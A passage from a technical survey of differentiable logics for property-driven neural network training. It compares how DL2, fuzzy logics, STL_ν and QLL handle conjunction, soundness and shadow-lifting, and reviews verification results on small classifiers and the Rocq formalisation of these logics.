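In DL2, a repeated conjunct counts twice. For example, suppose a model has one weight w and the specification contains two contradictory rules, w ≤ 0 and w ≥ 1. The loss is w + (1 − w) = 1 for every w between 0 and 1, so training favors neither rule. If the engineer writes the first rule twice, the loss becomes 1 + w, and training moves w to 0. The repetition changes which rule the model satisfies without changing the specification's logical meaning. Affeldt and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable in a specification language that deliberately distinguishes "A" from "A and A".

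Repetition has a stronger effect in some fuzzy logics. In product logic, a statement with the value 0.5 drops to 0.25 when it occurs twice in a conjunction. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement with the value 0.6 drops to 0.2 when it occurs twice and to 0, completely false, when it occurs three times.

STL_ν avoids this, but the grouping of conjuncts affects its gradient as well as its value. When three conjuncts are equal, a single list gives each a slope of 1/3, while "(A and B) and C" gives A and B slopes of 1/4 and C a slope of 1/2. With ten conjuncts nested the same way, the outermost has a slope of 1/2 and the two innermost have slopes of 1/512. Brackets that make no difference in ordinary logic therefore change how much each conjunct influences training. In QLL, the loss of an "and" is a smooth approximation of the largest loss among its conjuncts, and a number p, called the hardness,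 sets how close the approximation is. QLL gives up idempotence instead of associativity, by an amount that shrinks as p increases.

Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack more properties than the impossibility result requires. In Łukasiewicz logic, the conjunction of ten comparisons, each with value 0.89, has value 0. Small improvements leave it at 0, so training gets no gradient even though every comparison is nearly true.

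Ślusarz and colleagues also require "for all x, A and B" to have the same value as "(for all x, A) and (for all x, B)". The minimum is the only interpretation of "and" that satisfies this requirement. Suppose A has a DL2 loss of 1 at one input and 0 elsewhere, and B has a loss of 1 at a different input and 0 elsewhere. A search for the worst input of the conjunction finds a loss of 1, while separate searches for A and B find losses that add up to 2. How an engineer arranges the quantifiers therefore affects how strongly training penalizes violations.

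### Does shadow-lifting improve training?

The experiments give only mixed support. Varnai and Dimarogonas also tested an older formula based on arithmetic and geometric means, which has shadow-lifting but is not smooth. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot found a feasible solution, for each amount of initial guidance.

| Formula | No guidance | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
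| Arithmetic and geometric means | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| STL_ν, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The older formula did worst in every column. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it rewards increases in individual conjuncts too strongly, which draws the robot towards infeasible solutions. They also suspect that its jumps do not suit the learning algorithm. If so, shadow-lifting helps only when the rest of the formula is well designed.

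*Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) reports a test on a neural network that classifies German traffic signs. Signs belong to groups, such as speed limits, and the property requires the total probability of each group to be either very high or very low. Without a logical loss, the network satisfied the property in 22.15% of cases. Training with DL2 raised this to 84.12%, and training with Gödel logic, which lacks shadow-lifting, raised it to 99.39%. Accuracy fell from 56.73% without a logical loss to 31.92% with DL2 and 34.76% with Gödel logic.

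This property contains an "or" as well as an "and", so the difference may come from another part of the logic. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the best logic depends on the task. Shadow-lifting is reasonable to want from "and", but it does not predict which logic will train a given network best.

### When does a value mean "true"?

The requirements so far concern how values change, while adequacy concerns what they mean. Adequacy requires both soundness, which means that a formula with the value for "true" is true, and completeness, which means that a true formula has that value.

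Łukasiewicz logic is unsound because its "or", min(a + b, 1), can make a disjunction of false statements completely true. For example, if "7 ≤ 3" has the value 0.6, then "7 ≤ 3 or 7 ≤ 3" has the value 1. Yager logic with r = 2 has the same problem with "3 ≤ 2", which has the value 0.8. In Gödel and product logic, an "or" reaches 1 only if one of its parts does. Affeldt and colleagues list both Łukasiewicz and Yager logic as unsound.

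Using the maximum for "or" in Łukasiewicz logic does not remove the problem, because "not" and "implies" can rebuild the capped sum. "(Not A) implies B" has the value min(1 − (1 − a) + b, 1), which equals the capped sum min(a + b, 1). This fits Ślusarz and colleagues' report that their soundness proof does not work for Łukasiewicz logic unless they remove negation or implication.

All the fuzzy logics fail the second direction. For example, "5 ≤ 3" has the value 0.75. Its negation is true, but has the value 0.25 if "not a" is 1 − a. With the all-or-nothing negation that Affeldt and colleagues use for Gödel and product logic in 2026, it has the value 0, which means completely false.

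If a false formula has the highest possible value, training stops before the network satisfies the property. If a true formula has less than the highest value, training keeps changing the network after it satisfies the property, which can reduce its accuracy.

In STL_ν, positive values mean true and negative values mean false. "3 ≤ 3" has the value 0, and so does its negation, so if 0 counts as true, both statements are true. Ślusarz and colleagues considered counting only ∞ as true. They could then prove soundness, but the result was vacuous, because even "3 ≤ 5" has the value 2 and would not count as true.

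### What is a guarantee at zero worth?

DL2 has the cleanest result. Fischer and colleagues proved that its loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds. Capucci and colleagues call this "extremal" adequacy, because it gives a meaning only to the value at the end of the range. They consider it of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. It also doesn't explain why reducing the loss makes networks satisfy the property better, as experiments show.

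Their objection applies to all yes-or-no verdicts. If a robustness property allows the output to change by at most 0.05, a network whose output changes by 0.0499 satisfies it and one whose output changes by 0.0501 violates it, although the two behave almost identically. Capucci and colleagues designed QLL so that every value of the loss has a logical meaning.

DL2's "or" supports their point. Suppose two comparisons are violated by 0.1 and 5, which gives a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. After some training, the violations are 0.4 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.2. The loss has fallen by more than half, but the comparison closest to being true is now four times as far from being true. The theorem does not exclude this, because both losses are above 0.

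The theorem is still more useful than the criticism suggests. A DL2 loss of exactly 0 is common at a single input, because every "≤" comparison that holds contributes 0. If PGD searches a ball and finds no violation, the loss is 0 at every point it tried. The claim that the loss never reaches 0 is more plausible for the average over a data set, or for equalities between computed numbers, which rarely match exactly.

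The theorem also excludes the error found in Łukasiewicz logic. In DL2, "7 ≤ 3 or 7 ≤ 3" has a loss of 4 × 4 = 16.

A small loss above 0 is also informative, at least for formulas built from "≤" comparisons. If an "and" has a loss of c, no comparison in it is violated by more than c, because the violations add up to c. If an "or" of k comparisons has a loss of c, at least one of them is violated by no more than the k-th root of c. For instance, the head-on rule for ACAS Xu is an "or" of four comparisons, one for each turning advisory, so a loss of 0.0001 means that at least one of the four scores is too high by no more than 0.1. Driving the loss towards 0 therefore brings a formula closer to being true, although these bounds don't rank every pair of networks.

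A verifier needs a sharp threshold because it has to return yes or no, and DL2's theorem concerns the same question. If 0.05 is a real safety limit, 0.0501 is a violation. An engineer who chose 0.05 arbitrarily can change it.

DL2's theorem concerns one input at a time, so it doesn't cover the parts of a ball that the search has missed. The same limit applies to QLL, for which Capucci and colleagues prove that a formula's loss corresponds exactly to how well the network satisfies it. DL2's theorem also doesn't ensure that gradient descent will reach a loss of 0. If the two comparisons in an "or" are each violated by 0.01, the slope of the logical loss with respect to each violation is also only 0.01. The gradient of the logical loss therefore shrinks as the formula gets close to being true, and the prediction loss can more easily outweigh it.

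## Do networks trained this way pass formal verification?

Some do, but far fewer than the results of attacks on the same networks suggest. Whether a network passes also depends heavily on the property, the size of the region and the logic.

### Three measures

Researchers usually report three percentages for a trained network, all on samples that they kept out of training:

- Prediction accuracy is the share of samples for which the network gives the right answer.
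- Attack survival is the share for which an attack, usually PGD, finds no violation in the ε-ball. Many papers call it "constraint security".
- Verified satisfaction is the share for which a verifier proves the property over the whole ball.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) formally defines the last two and a weaker measure, the share of random points in the ball that satisfy the property.

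A proof rules out every possible attack, so on the same samples verified satisfaction can't exceed attack survival. Attack survival counts a sample as a success whenever the attack finds no violation, even if one exists. A better attack can therefore lower attack survival for the same network.

Verified satisfaction can be lower than the true share of samples that satisfy the property, because the verifier may run out of time before deciding some of them. The true share lies between the share proved and the share either proved or undecided.

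Early work relied on attacks. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 on labelled, partly labelled and unlabelled data. They also took only seconds to find inputs that met their queries, even for ResNet-50, a large image classifier. Several of the properties below come from that work, but its results do not prove that the properties hold across whole regions of inputs.

### Seven logics on small image classifiers

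The fullest comparison is in the 2026 paper in which Flinkow and colleagues introduced QLL. They compared it with DL2, STL_ν and four fuzzy logics, and with a baseline trained only for accuracy. The data were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and photographs of dice. The main results cover four properties, each of which has to hold throughout a ball:

- Strong classification robustness: the raw score of the correct class stays above a fixed threshold.
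- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- Clothing/footwear: a piece of clothing scores higher for its own class than for any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear.
- Exactly-one: for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network predicts exactly one as visible.

Flinkow and colleagues trained every network five times from different random seeds, with the same settings for each logic. They then ran Marabou on a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table shows average percentages for classification robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.2. "Own attack" means PGD with the loss used to train the network, and "QLL attack" means PGD with QLL's loss.

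| Logic | Accuracy | Survives own attack | Survives QLL attack | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| STL_ν, ν = 5 | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
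| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The fuzzy logics look best when judged by attack survival, but Marabou did not verify any image for the networks trained with them. It found counterexamples for at least 99.5% of the images and left the rest undecided, so slow verification doesn't explain the result. The QLL attack also found violations around nearly every image.

The fuzzy attacks found counterexamples only slightly more often than random sampling did. For the Gödel networks, random points satisfied the property 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for points chosen by the Gödel attack. For the baseline, random points satisfied it 94.0% of the time. Training used the same search, so it probably found few counterexamples, and the logical loss changed the networks very little.

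DL2's results varied widely between runs, with an average of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6 points. For five percentages to have that average and spread, one of them must be at least 46, so the other four total less than 6 points. One DL2 run therefore did about as well as the average QLL run, and the other four came close to zero.

QLL's verified share averaged 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points between runs. The standard deviation was 4.0 points for its attack survival and 28.8 for its undecided share, so much of the spread in the verified share may reflect how often Marabou ran out of time rather than differences in robustness. Given the attack results, the true average is probably between 46% and 68%.

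Verification is easier on a smaller ball. At ε = 0.1, half the training radius, Marabou proved the property for 88.2% of images with QLL and 38.6% with DL2, but still only 1.4% with STL_ν and none with the fuzzy logics. An engineer who needs a guarantee at one radius may do better by training at a larger one.

### The ranking on other properties

The detailed results in the QLL paper are less uniform than its introduction suggests. The introduction states that QLL has substantially higher verification rates than every competing logic on each of the four properties. This table gives the percentage that Marabou proved at the training radius, with ν and p both set to 5.

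| Property and data | Baseline | DL2 | STL_ν | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 15.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly-one, dice | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
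| Not-both, dice | 12.4 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |

STL_ν and QLL tie exactly on strong classification robustness because they give it the same loss, the threshold minus the score. The property is weak, since a network can satisfy it by giving every class a high score.

For clothing/footwear, the paper's introduction gives QLL 97.4% and the main table gives 87.2%, because the introduction uses p = 1 and the table uses p = 5. The introduction also uses STL_ν's best result, 28.4% at ν = 1, so it compares each logic at its best setting, though DL2 has no such setting to choose. QLL's accuracy is slightly lower at p = 1 (84.4%) than at p = 5 (85.2%), and the baseline's is 87.4%.

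The clothing/footwear figures probably include some images that pass trivially. Trousers and bags belong to neither group, so the property places no constraint on the network for those images. They make up about a fifth of the data, and the baseline's verified share was exactly 19.0% in all five runs. If that 19.0% consists of the trousers and bags, the baseline satisfied the property on none of the other images, DL2 on about 15% of them, and QLL on about 84% at p = 5 and 97% at p = 1.

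All the logics did poorly on the exactly-one property. QLL led STL_ν by 4.1 points, but each had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. The test set has only 68 photographs, so each one counts for 1.5 points.

Not-both is an easier version of the dice property that only forbids predicting two opposite faces together. On this property, STL_ν and QLL are close at every setting, with STL_ν ranging from 71.5% to 82.4% and QLL from 69.7% to 82.9%. The results for Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the baseline to the last decimal in accuracy, share proved and share unknown, including the standard deviations, so the logical loss apparently had no effect on those networks. For Gödel logic, a likely cause is the all-or-nothing "not" that the paper lists, which gives training no usable gradient.

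Results on the dice have also changed a lot between presentations. In a 2025 poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained with ε = 16/255 and tested a forerunner of QLL. Marabou proved the not-both property for all 66 images it could decide when the network was trained with the new logic, and for none of the 49 it could decide when the network was trained with DL2.

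*Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, January 2026) reports a verified share of 83.8% for DL2 at ε = 4/255. The May paper reports 13.5% for the same property and radius. The January networks may have been trained on balls of 16/255, like those on the poster, which would make 4/255 an easy test. Whatever the cause, DL2's score seems to depend as much on the set-up as on the logic.

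### An earlier comparison with DL2 and fuzzy logic

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) trained a similar small MNIST network for strong classification robustness, with ε = 0.4 and a threshold of 3.0. No attack succeeded against the networks trained with DL2 or fuzzy logic. Marabou then checked 500 images at several radii, again with 30 seconds for each.

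The published percentages leave out the images on which Marabou ran out of time. At the full radius they are 20.51% for DL2 (73 of 356) and 9.22% for fuzzy logic (27 of 293). Dividing by all 500 images instead makes the figures comparable with those from 2026:

| Radius ε | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.0% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 76.8% | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 36.6% | 31.4% |
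| 0.4 | 0% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

Training clearly helped. DL2 and fuzzy logic gave similar results at the smaller radii. The difference is larger at ε = 0.4, but even that is uncertain because Marabou left 144 images undecided for DL2 and 207 for fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic's failure in 2026 was on a different property, one that combines several comparisons.

The baseline survived the attack on 79.68% of test images, but the attack must have missed most of the counterexamples, because Marabou found one around each of the 500 images at the same radius. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the baseline's survival to the weakness of the property, which therefore can't be the main reason.

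Affeldt and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence of how the logics perform in training, but note that its interpretations of them differ slightly from those in their own formal account. For example, its fuzzy version of ≤ divides the violation by |s| + |t| rather than s + t. This avoids the sign errors that negative numbers cause, but it makes "3 ≤ s" completely false for every negative s, so the gradient is 0 for those values.

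The same study also covers properties that were trained for but not verified, including the rule about groups of traffic signs. In the traffic-sign experiment, the networks were at least 98% accurate, and attack survival rose from 63.61% for the baseline to 88.61% with DL2 and to between 92.77% and 94.21% with the fuzzy logics. In Flinkow and colleagues' earlier test, accuracy was below 60% and the logics differed far more.

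A network can also survive most attacks while classifying images poorly. One rule for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was that if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it must rate "dog" at least as likely as "frog". The other nine classes had similar rules. Training with Łukasiewicz logic raised attack survival from 36.96% to 97.07%, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. The network had learned to keep the probability of the correct class low, so that the rule no longer applied. DL2 raised survival only to 61.69%, but accuracy rose slightly, to 65.54%.

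A network can satisfy a rule simply because the rule's precondition is never true, and accuracy doesn't always reveal this. One rule about the total probabilities of even and odd digits had two halves, and with four of the fuzzy variants, one half never applied to any image. Attack survival still exceeded 99.5%, and accuracy hardly changed. Detecting the problem requires counting how often each precondition is true.

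### Controllers

For the gliding drone, Flinkow and colleagues report only the results of attacks. The table shows the percentage of test points that survived them. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so there were apparently 64 test points.

| Property | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81–85.94 |
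| Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast: pitch up | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 |
| Close to the line: output changes slowly | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 |

DL2 does better on the second property and fuzzy logic on the fourth, so neither is better overall for this controller. Training for the fourth property also increased the typical steering error the most, to about five times the baseline's with DL2 and six times with fuzzy logic. Given the MNIST results, these survival rates are a poor guide to how many of the 64 regions a verifier would approve.

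Kessler and colleagues did try to verify controllers for this drone, using Vehicle and CORA, a tool that computes which states a system can reach. They trained the networks with their own robust training method, which improved performance and robustness, but they describe the methods as limited in scope and usefulness. They attribute this to systematic limitations of both tools and to the complexity of the drone's dynamics, which restricts how much of its behaviour CORA can cover.

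Sometimes the verifier can't process the network. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a network that takes images as input and was trained with a differentiable logic. Its developers checked robustness with α,β-CROWN and tried four other verifiers through a common interface. Of those four, one returned an inconclusive result, two did not support some of the network's operations, and one stopped with a generic error.

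### Why did QLL do better?

Flinkow and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for their 2026 results: the range of values that a logic uses, shadow-lifting, and connectives that approach the minimum and maximum.

The evidence is strongest for the range of the loss. On strong classification robustness, STL_ν and QLL differ from DL2 only in keeping a signed margin once the comparison holds, and their verified share is several times higher. The signed loss affects both the search for violations and the weight updates, and it is unclear from the experiment which effect matters more. Training every logic with the same QLL attack and changing only the loss for the weight updates would help separate them.

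The case for shadow-lifting is weaker. Flinkow and colleagues think their results confirm its importance, because the fuzzy logics do worse than DL2, STL_ν and QLL. However, product logic has shadow-lifting and does no better than the other fuzzy logics. All four fuzzy logics also range from 0 to 1, which could explain their results equally well, as the paper acknowledges. The earlier comparison by Flinkow and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that strong derivatives matter more. On the traffic signs, the two logics with shadow-lifting, DL2 and product logic, had the lowest attack survival of the five, though the fuzzy logics were close together.

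Flinkow and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive on whether using the minimum and maximum helps. Gödel logic uses them directly, Yager logic approximates them and product logic does neither, yet the three perform alike. The results for different values of p are slight evidence against a benefit. On clothing/footwear, QLL's verified share was highest at p = 1, where its "and" is furthest from the maximum, and lower at p = 2, 5 and 10 (90.4%, 87.2% and 88.0%).

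These three features are not enough even together, because STL_ν has all of them and Marabou still proved classification robustness for none of the MNIST images on the network trained with it. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that gradients explain the remaining difference between STL_ν and QLL, because the gradients of STL_ν's "and" deviate more from those of the maximum than the gradients of QLL's "and" do.

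There is also a simpler possibility, which follows from the formula. QLL combines conditions with the values a_1, …, a_n by

(1/p) × log(e^(p·a_1) + … + e^(p·a_n)).

Lower values are truer. For classification robustness, each a_i is the score of class i minus the score of the correct class. With p = 1, the result is exactly the cross-entropy loss. Training then minimises the cross-entropy at the worst point in the ball, as in ordinary adversarial training, plus the usual loss on the original image. The 46.0% result used p = 5, which multiplies the scores by 5 before computing the cross-entropy and divides the loss by 5 afterwards.

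QLL may do well on this property because it is close to a method that people already knew to work. The QLL attack is also close to a standard attack on classifiers, which may be why it exposed the fuzzy networks' weaknesses so easily. The comparison includes no network with ordinary adversarial training, so it can't show whether QLL improves on that method. QLL's advantage would be that the same translation also covers properties that have no standard loss, such as those of the dice, but on those properties its lead over STL_ν is small or absent.

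### How far do these results reach?

The researchers who introduced QLL also ran the tests that favour it, and two of them, Capucci and Komendantskaya, also wrote the separate paper on its theory. They published their code and used one rule for weighting the two losses, without tuning it for each logic. Using a fixed rule prevents them from favouring QLL through tuning, but the rule may still suit some logics better than others. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

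The networks are also very small. The MNIST classifier has four layers, including two convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns) with 4 and 8 channels. Even so, verification took almost nine days, while training took less than four. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative" and don't claim that they reflect real applications. There seems to be no larger study that trains networks with several differentiable logics and then verifies them.

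A comparison with certified training is missing too. PGD searches for a point in the ball with high loss, but the loss it finds may be lower than the worst loss there. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the worst loss and minimizes that bound. A low enough bound proves the property for that ball. Flinkow and colleagues named certified training as their next step, but the 2026 experiments still use PGD.

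## What has been proved about these logics in Rocq?

Experiments can compare logics on particular networks, but they cannot show that an "and" behaves as intended at every possible value. Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq to check this. Their 2024 conference paper describes 4,281 lines of definitions and proofs, and the extension they submitted to the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in February 2026 has 9,372. The extension covers Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic, DL2, STL_ν and STL_∞. Higher values are truer in all of them, so DL2's truth values run from −∞ to 0.

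### How Rocq represents a formula

A proof about all formulas of a logic needs an exact definition of "formula". The Rocq development provides one as a type called expr, which follows the common syntax of Ślusarz and colleagues. It is a dependent type, meaning that the type itself contains values, such as the length of a vector. Slightly shortened, three of its rules are:

```
dl_real   : R -> expr realT
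dl_not    : expr (boolT neg_def ...) -> expr (boolT neg_def ...)
dl_lookup : expr (vectorT n) -> expr (indexT n) -> expr realT
```

The arrows separate a rule's inputs from its output. The rule dl_real turns a real number into an expression. The rule dl_lookup takes a vector of n numbers and a position, and returns the number at that position. The type of the position contains the same n, so Rocq rejects any position beyond the end of the vector.

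The rule dl_not takes a formula and returns its negation, but only if the formula's type contains the flag neg_def ("negation defined"). DL2 has no numerical operation for "not", so its formulas have the flag neg_undef instead, and Rocq rejects "not A" in DL2 as a type error. Proofs about DL2 therefore don't have to handle negation. The 2024 version has only the flag for negation, and the 2026 version adds three more, one for implication, one for the minimum and maximum, and one for a second pair of "and" and "or".

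Each logic then has its own interpretation function. Affeldt and colleagues write the ε-δ-robustness condition once and get a loss by applying DL2's function to it. Their language has no "for all", so the formula expresses the condition at one given input x.

The result has type "real number" in nearly every case, whatever the logic. This type does not restrict fuzzy values to between 0 and 1 or DL2 values to at most 0, so separate lemmas have to prove these bounds.

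Small choices in the encoding affect how much work the proofs take. The 2024 version stored the parts of a long "and" in a list, so proofs repeatedly had to show that a given formula belonged to the list. The 2026 version instead uses a function from positions to formulas, which removed about 650 lines.

### A common algebra

Logicians often compare fuzzy logics by asking whether their operations form a residuated lattice. In these logics, such a structure has the minimum ∧, the maximum ∨, a second "and" written ⊙, and an implication ⇒. The operation ⊙ must be commutative and associative, and it needs a unit, a value that changes nothing when combined with another. The implication must satisfy the residuation law:

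x ⊙ y ≤ z exactly when y ≤ (x ⇒ z).

In words, x and y together are enough for z exactly when y alone is enough for "x implies z". This law determines the implication completely, because x ⇒ z must be the largest y for which x ⊙ y is at most z. Defining implication this way is the second of the two constructions that van Krieken and colleagues describe for fuzzy logics.

In DL2, ⊙ is addition and its unit is 0. The original DL2 has no implication of this kind, so Affeldt and colleagues add one, x ⇒ z = −max(x − z, 0). The residuation law then says that x + y ≤ z exactly when y ≤ −max(x − z, 0). The proof has two directions:

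1. Suppose that y ≤ −max(x − z, 0). The maximum is at least x − z, so y ≤ z − x, and therefore x + y ≤ z.
2. Suppose that x + y ≤ z. If x > z, the implication has the value z − x, and subtracting x from both sides gives y ≤ z − x. If x ≤ z, the implication has the value 0, and y ≤ 0 because DL2 has no positive truth values.

The last step depends on the range lemma, because if positive values were possible, x = −2, y = 1 and z = −1 would be a counterexample to the law. The written proof in the 2026 paper covers x = z and x > z but omits x < z. The missing case is easy to prove, but Rocq would not accept a proof without it.

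The new implication measures how much less true the conclusion is than the premise, which differs from the ordinary meaning of "implies". For example, "3 ≤ 2" has the value −1 and "5 ≤ 2" has the value −3, so "3 ≤ 2 implies 5 ≤ 2" has the value −2. In ordinary logic that statement is true because its premise is false, and the original DL2 gives it a loss of 0. The theorem that a DL2 loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true therefore does not extend to formulas with the new implication. Training with it would push the network to make the conclusion at least as true as the premise, even at inputs where the premise is false.

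DL2 is closely related to product logic. The function e^x turns sums into products, so it maps DL2's ⊙ to product logic's multiplication. It also maps the new implication to product logic's z/x, capped at 1. Its values include every truth value of product logic except 0, which means completely false. This explains why DL2 has no value for "false" and why the two logics share so many properties.

The difficulty of the algebraic proofs varies with the formulas. Proving that DL2's addition is associative takes one line, because the library already contains this fact for real numbers. Proving the same property for Yager logic, whose "and" involves powers and roots, takes about 100 lines.

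### Which logic has which properties?

The table summarises the results of Affeldt and colleagues. "Double negation" means "not not A" has the same value as A. "Dual" means ⊙ has a matching "or", related to it by De Morgan's laws. A dash means the logic lacks a connective that the property requires. "Rocq" marks a counterexample checked in Rocq, and "paper" marks a negative result with only a written argument.

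| Logic | Residuated lattice | "Not A" is "A implies false" | Double negation | Dual | A ⊙ A = A | Shadow-lifting | Sound calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no (Rocq) | yes | yes | no (paper) | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no (Rocq) | no (paper) | yes |
| Yager | yes | yes | yes | yes | no (Rocq) | no (paper) | unknown |
| Product | yes | yes | no (Rocq) | yes | no (Rocq) | yes | yes |
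| DL2 | yes | – | – | – | no | yes | yes |
| STL_ν | no | – | yes | – | yes | yes | none |
| STL_∞ | yes | no (Rocq) | yes | yes | yes | no (paper) | yes |

STL_ν has no ⊙, so its entries for "A ⊙ A = A" and shadow-lifting are about its "and" for lists. The two unmarked negative results have simple reasons. DL2 fails "A ⊙ A = A" because adding a value other than 0 to itself changes it, and STL_ν cannot be a lattice because the value of its "and" depends on how its arguments are grouped.

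The fuzzy counterexamples all use the formula "1 = 2" because it is neither completely true nor completely false. Its scaled comparison has the value 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The formula "1 = 2 ⊙ 1 = 2" has the value 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 in Łukasiewicz logic and 4/9 in product logic. Gödel and product logic give "not (1 = 2)" the value 0, so the double negation has the value 1 instead of 2/3.

The counterexample for STL_∞ concerns negation. The statement "1 ≤ 2" has the value 1, so its negation has the value −1. But "1 ≤ 2 implies false" has the value −∞, because implication in STL_∞ returns the value of the conclusion whenever the conclusion has a lower value than the premise.

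Affeldt and colleagues single out product logic and DL2 as promising because only these two are residuated lattices with both shadow-lifting and a sound calculus. In the 2026 experiments, these properties did not help networks trained with product logic pass verification. The algebra shows how engineers can rewrite formulas without changing their value, which is more useful for compiling formulas than for training with gradient descent.

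### Shadow-lifting and a missing half of a proof

The definition of shadow-lifting uses partial derivatives, which Rocq's analysis library lacked. The formalization therefore first defines them as the limit of (f(a + h·e_i) − f(a))/h as h approaches 0, where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.

The proofs for DL2 and product logic are short. When all M + 1 conjuncts equal p, each partial derivative is 1 for DL2's sum and p^M for the product, and both are positive.

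The proof for STL_ν takes much more work, because the logic's "and" uses different formulas depending on whether the smallest conjunct value is positive or negative. Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof only for the positive case. The negative case matters more in training, since it applies whenever at least one conjunct is false.

Suppose that M + 1 conjuncts all have the negative value p, and that one of them changes to p + h. If h is positive, the smallest value is still p, and the changed conjunct is at relative distance d = h/p from it. The conjunction has the value

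p × (M + e^d × e^(νd)) / (M + e^(νd)).

Subtracting the old value p and dividing by h gives

e^(νd) / (M + e^(νd)) × (e^d − 1)/d.

As h approaches 0, so does d. The first fraction then approaches 1/(M + 1) and the second approaches 1, so the slope from above is 1/(M + 1).

If h is negative, the changed conjunct becomes the smallest. The other M conjuncts are now at relative distance d = −h/(p + h), and the rate of change is

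1/(M·e^(νd) + 1) + M·e^(νd)/(M·e^(νd) + 1) × ((p + h)·e^d − p)/h.

The first term approaches 1/(M + 1). In the last fraction, the numerator and denominator both approach 0, so L'Hôpital's rule allows replacing them with their derivatives. The numerator's derivative is h·e^d/(p + h), which approaches 0, and the denominator's is 1. The second term therefore approaches 0, and the slope from below is also 1/(M + 1).

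The slope does not depend on ν or p. It is 1/2 for each of two conjuncts and 1/10 for each of ten. The calculation shows directly that each slope exists. Symmetry and idempotence also suggest these values, since the slopes should be equal and raising all conjuncts together by h raises the conjunction by h, but that argument assumes that the conjunction is differentiable.

Rocq's library also lacked L'Hôpital's rule, so the authors proved it, following Walter Rudin's textbook. Rudin's proof implicitly treats the two functions as 0 at the point where the limit is taken, although the theorem only assumes that they approach 0 there. The formal proof has to replace them with copies that are 0 at that point. The public library now includes the rule for finite limits.

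A shorter proof avoids L'Hôpital's rule, which Affeldt and colleagues write is required. The expression (p + h)·e^d equals p at h = 0, so the difficult fraction is the difference quotient of that expression. Its limit is, by definition, the derivative at 0.

The original definition of shadow-lifting covers every p other than 0, but the Rocq definition covers only p > 0. DL2 has no positive truth values, so its printed lemma concerns only points outside the logic's range. The lemma for the negative case of STL_ν, printed in the 2024 paper, also assumes p > 0, although STL_ν uses that formula only when the minimum is negative. The conclusion is still right, because the calculation above works for either sign.

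The paper also conjectures that the definition could drop the condition that the conjuncts are equal. This would work for DL2, whose slopes are 1 everywhere, but it cannot work for STL_ν, because improving one conjunct can lower the value of the conjunction when the conjuncts differ.

For the fuzzy logics and STL_∞, the argument that they lack shadow-lifting has been made only on paper, not in Rocq. The stated reason is that the minimum or maximum in these logics makes them non-differentiable at some points. This fully explains the failure of Gödel logic and STL_∞, but Łukasiewicz logic also fails where its "and" is flat at 0, even though the slope is well defined there.

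### From STL_ν to the minimum

A further theorem from 2026 justifies treating STL_∞ as the limit of STL_ν. When all conjuncts are positive, a conjunct at relative distance d from the smallest has weight e^(−νd). As ν grows, this weight shrinks to 0 unless d is 0, so the weighted average tends to the minimum. The 2026 formalisation does not include the matching result for "or" and the maximum.

Although the values converge, the slopes do not when the conjuncts are equal, because every finite ν gives each conjunct a slope of 1/(M + 1) and the minimum has no derivative there. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that STL_ν and STL_∞ together cover all the properties in their table. However, neither logic defines "not A" as "A implies false", and an engineer still has to train with one particular ν, at which the grouping of conjuncts affects the result.

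### What can be derived from what?

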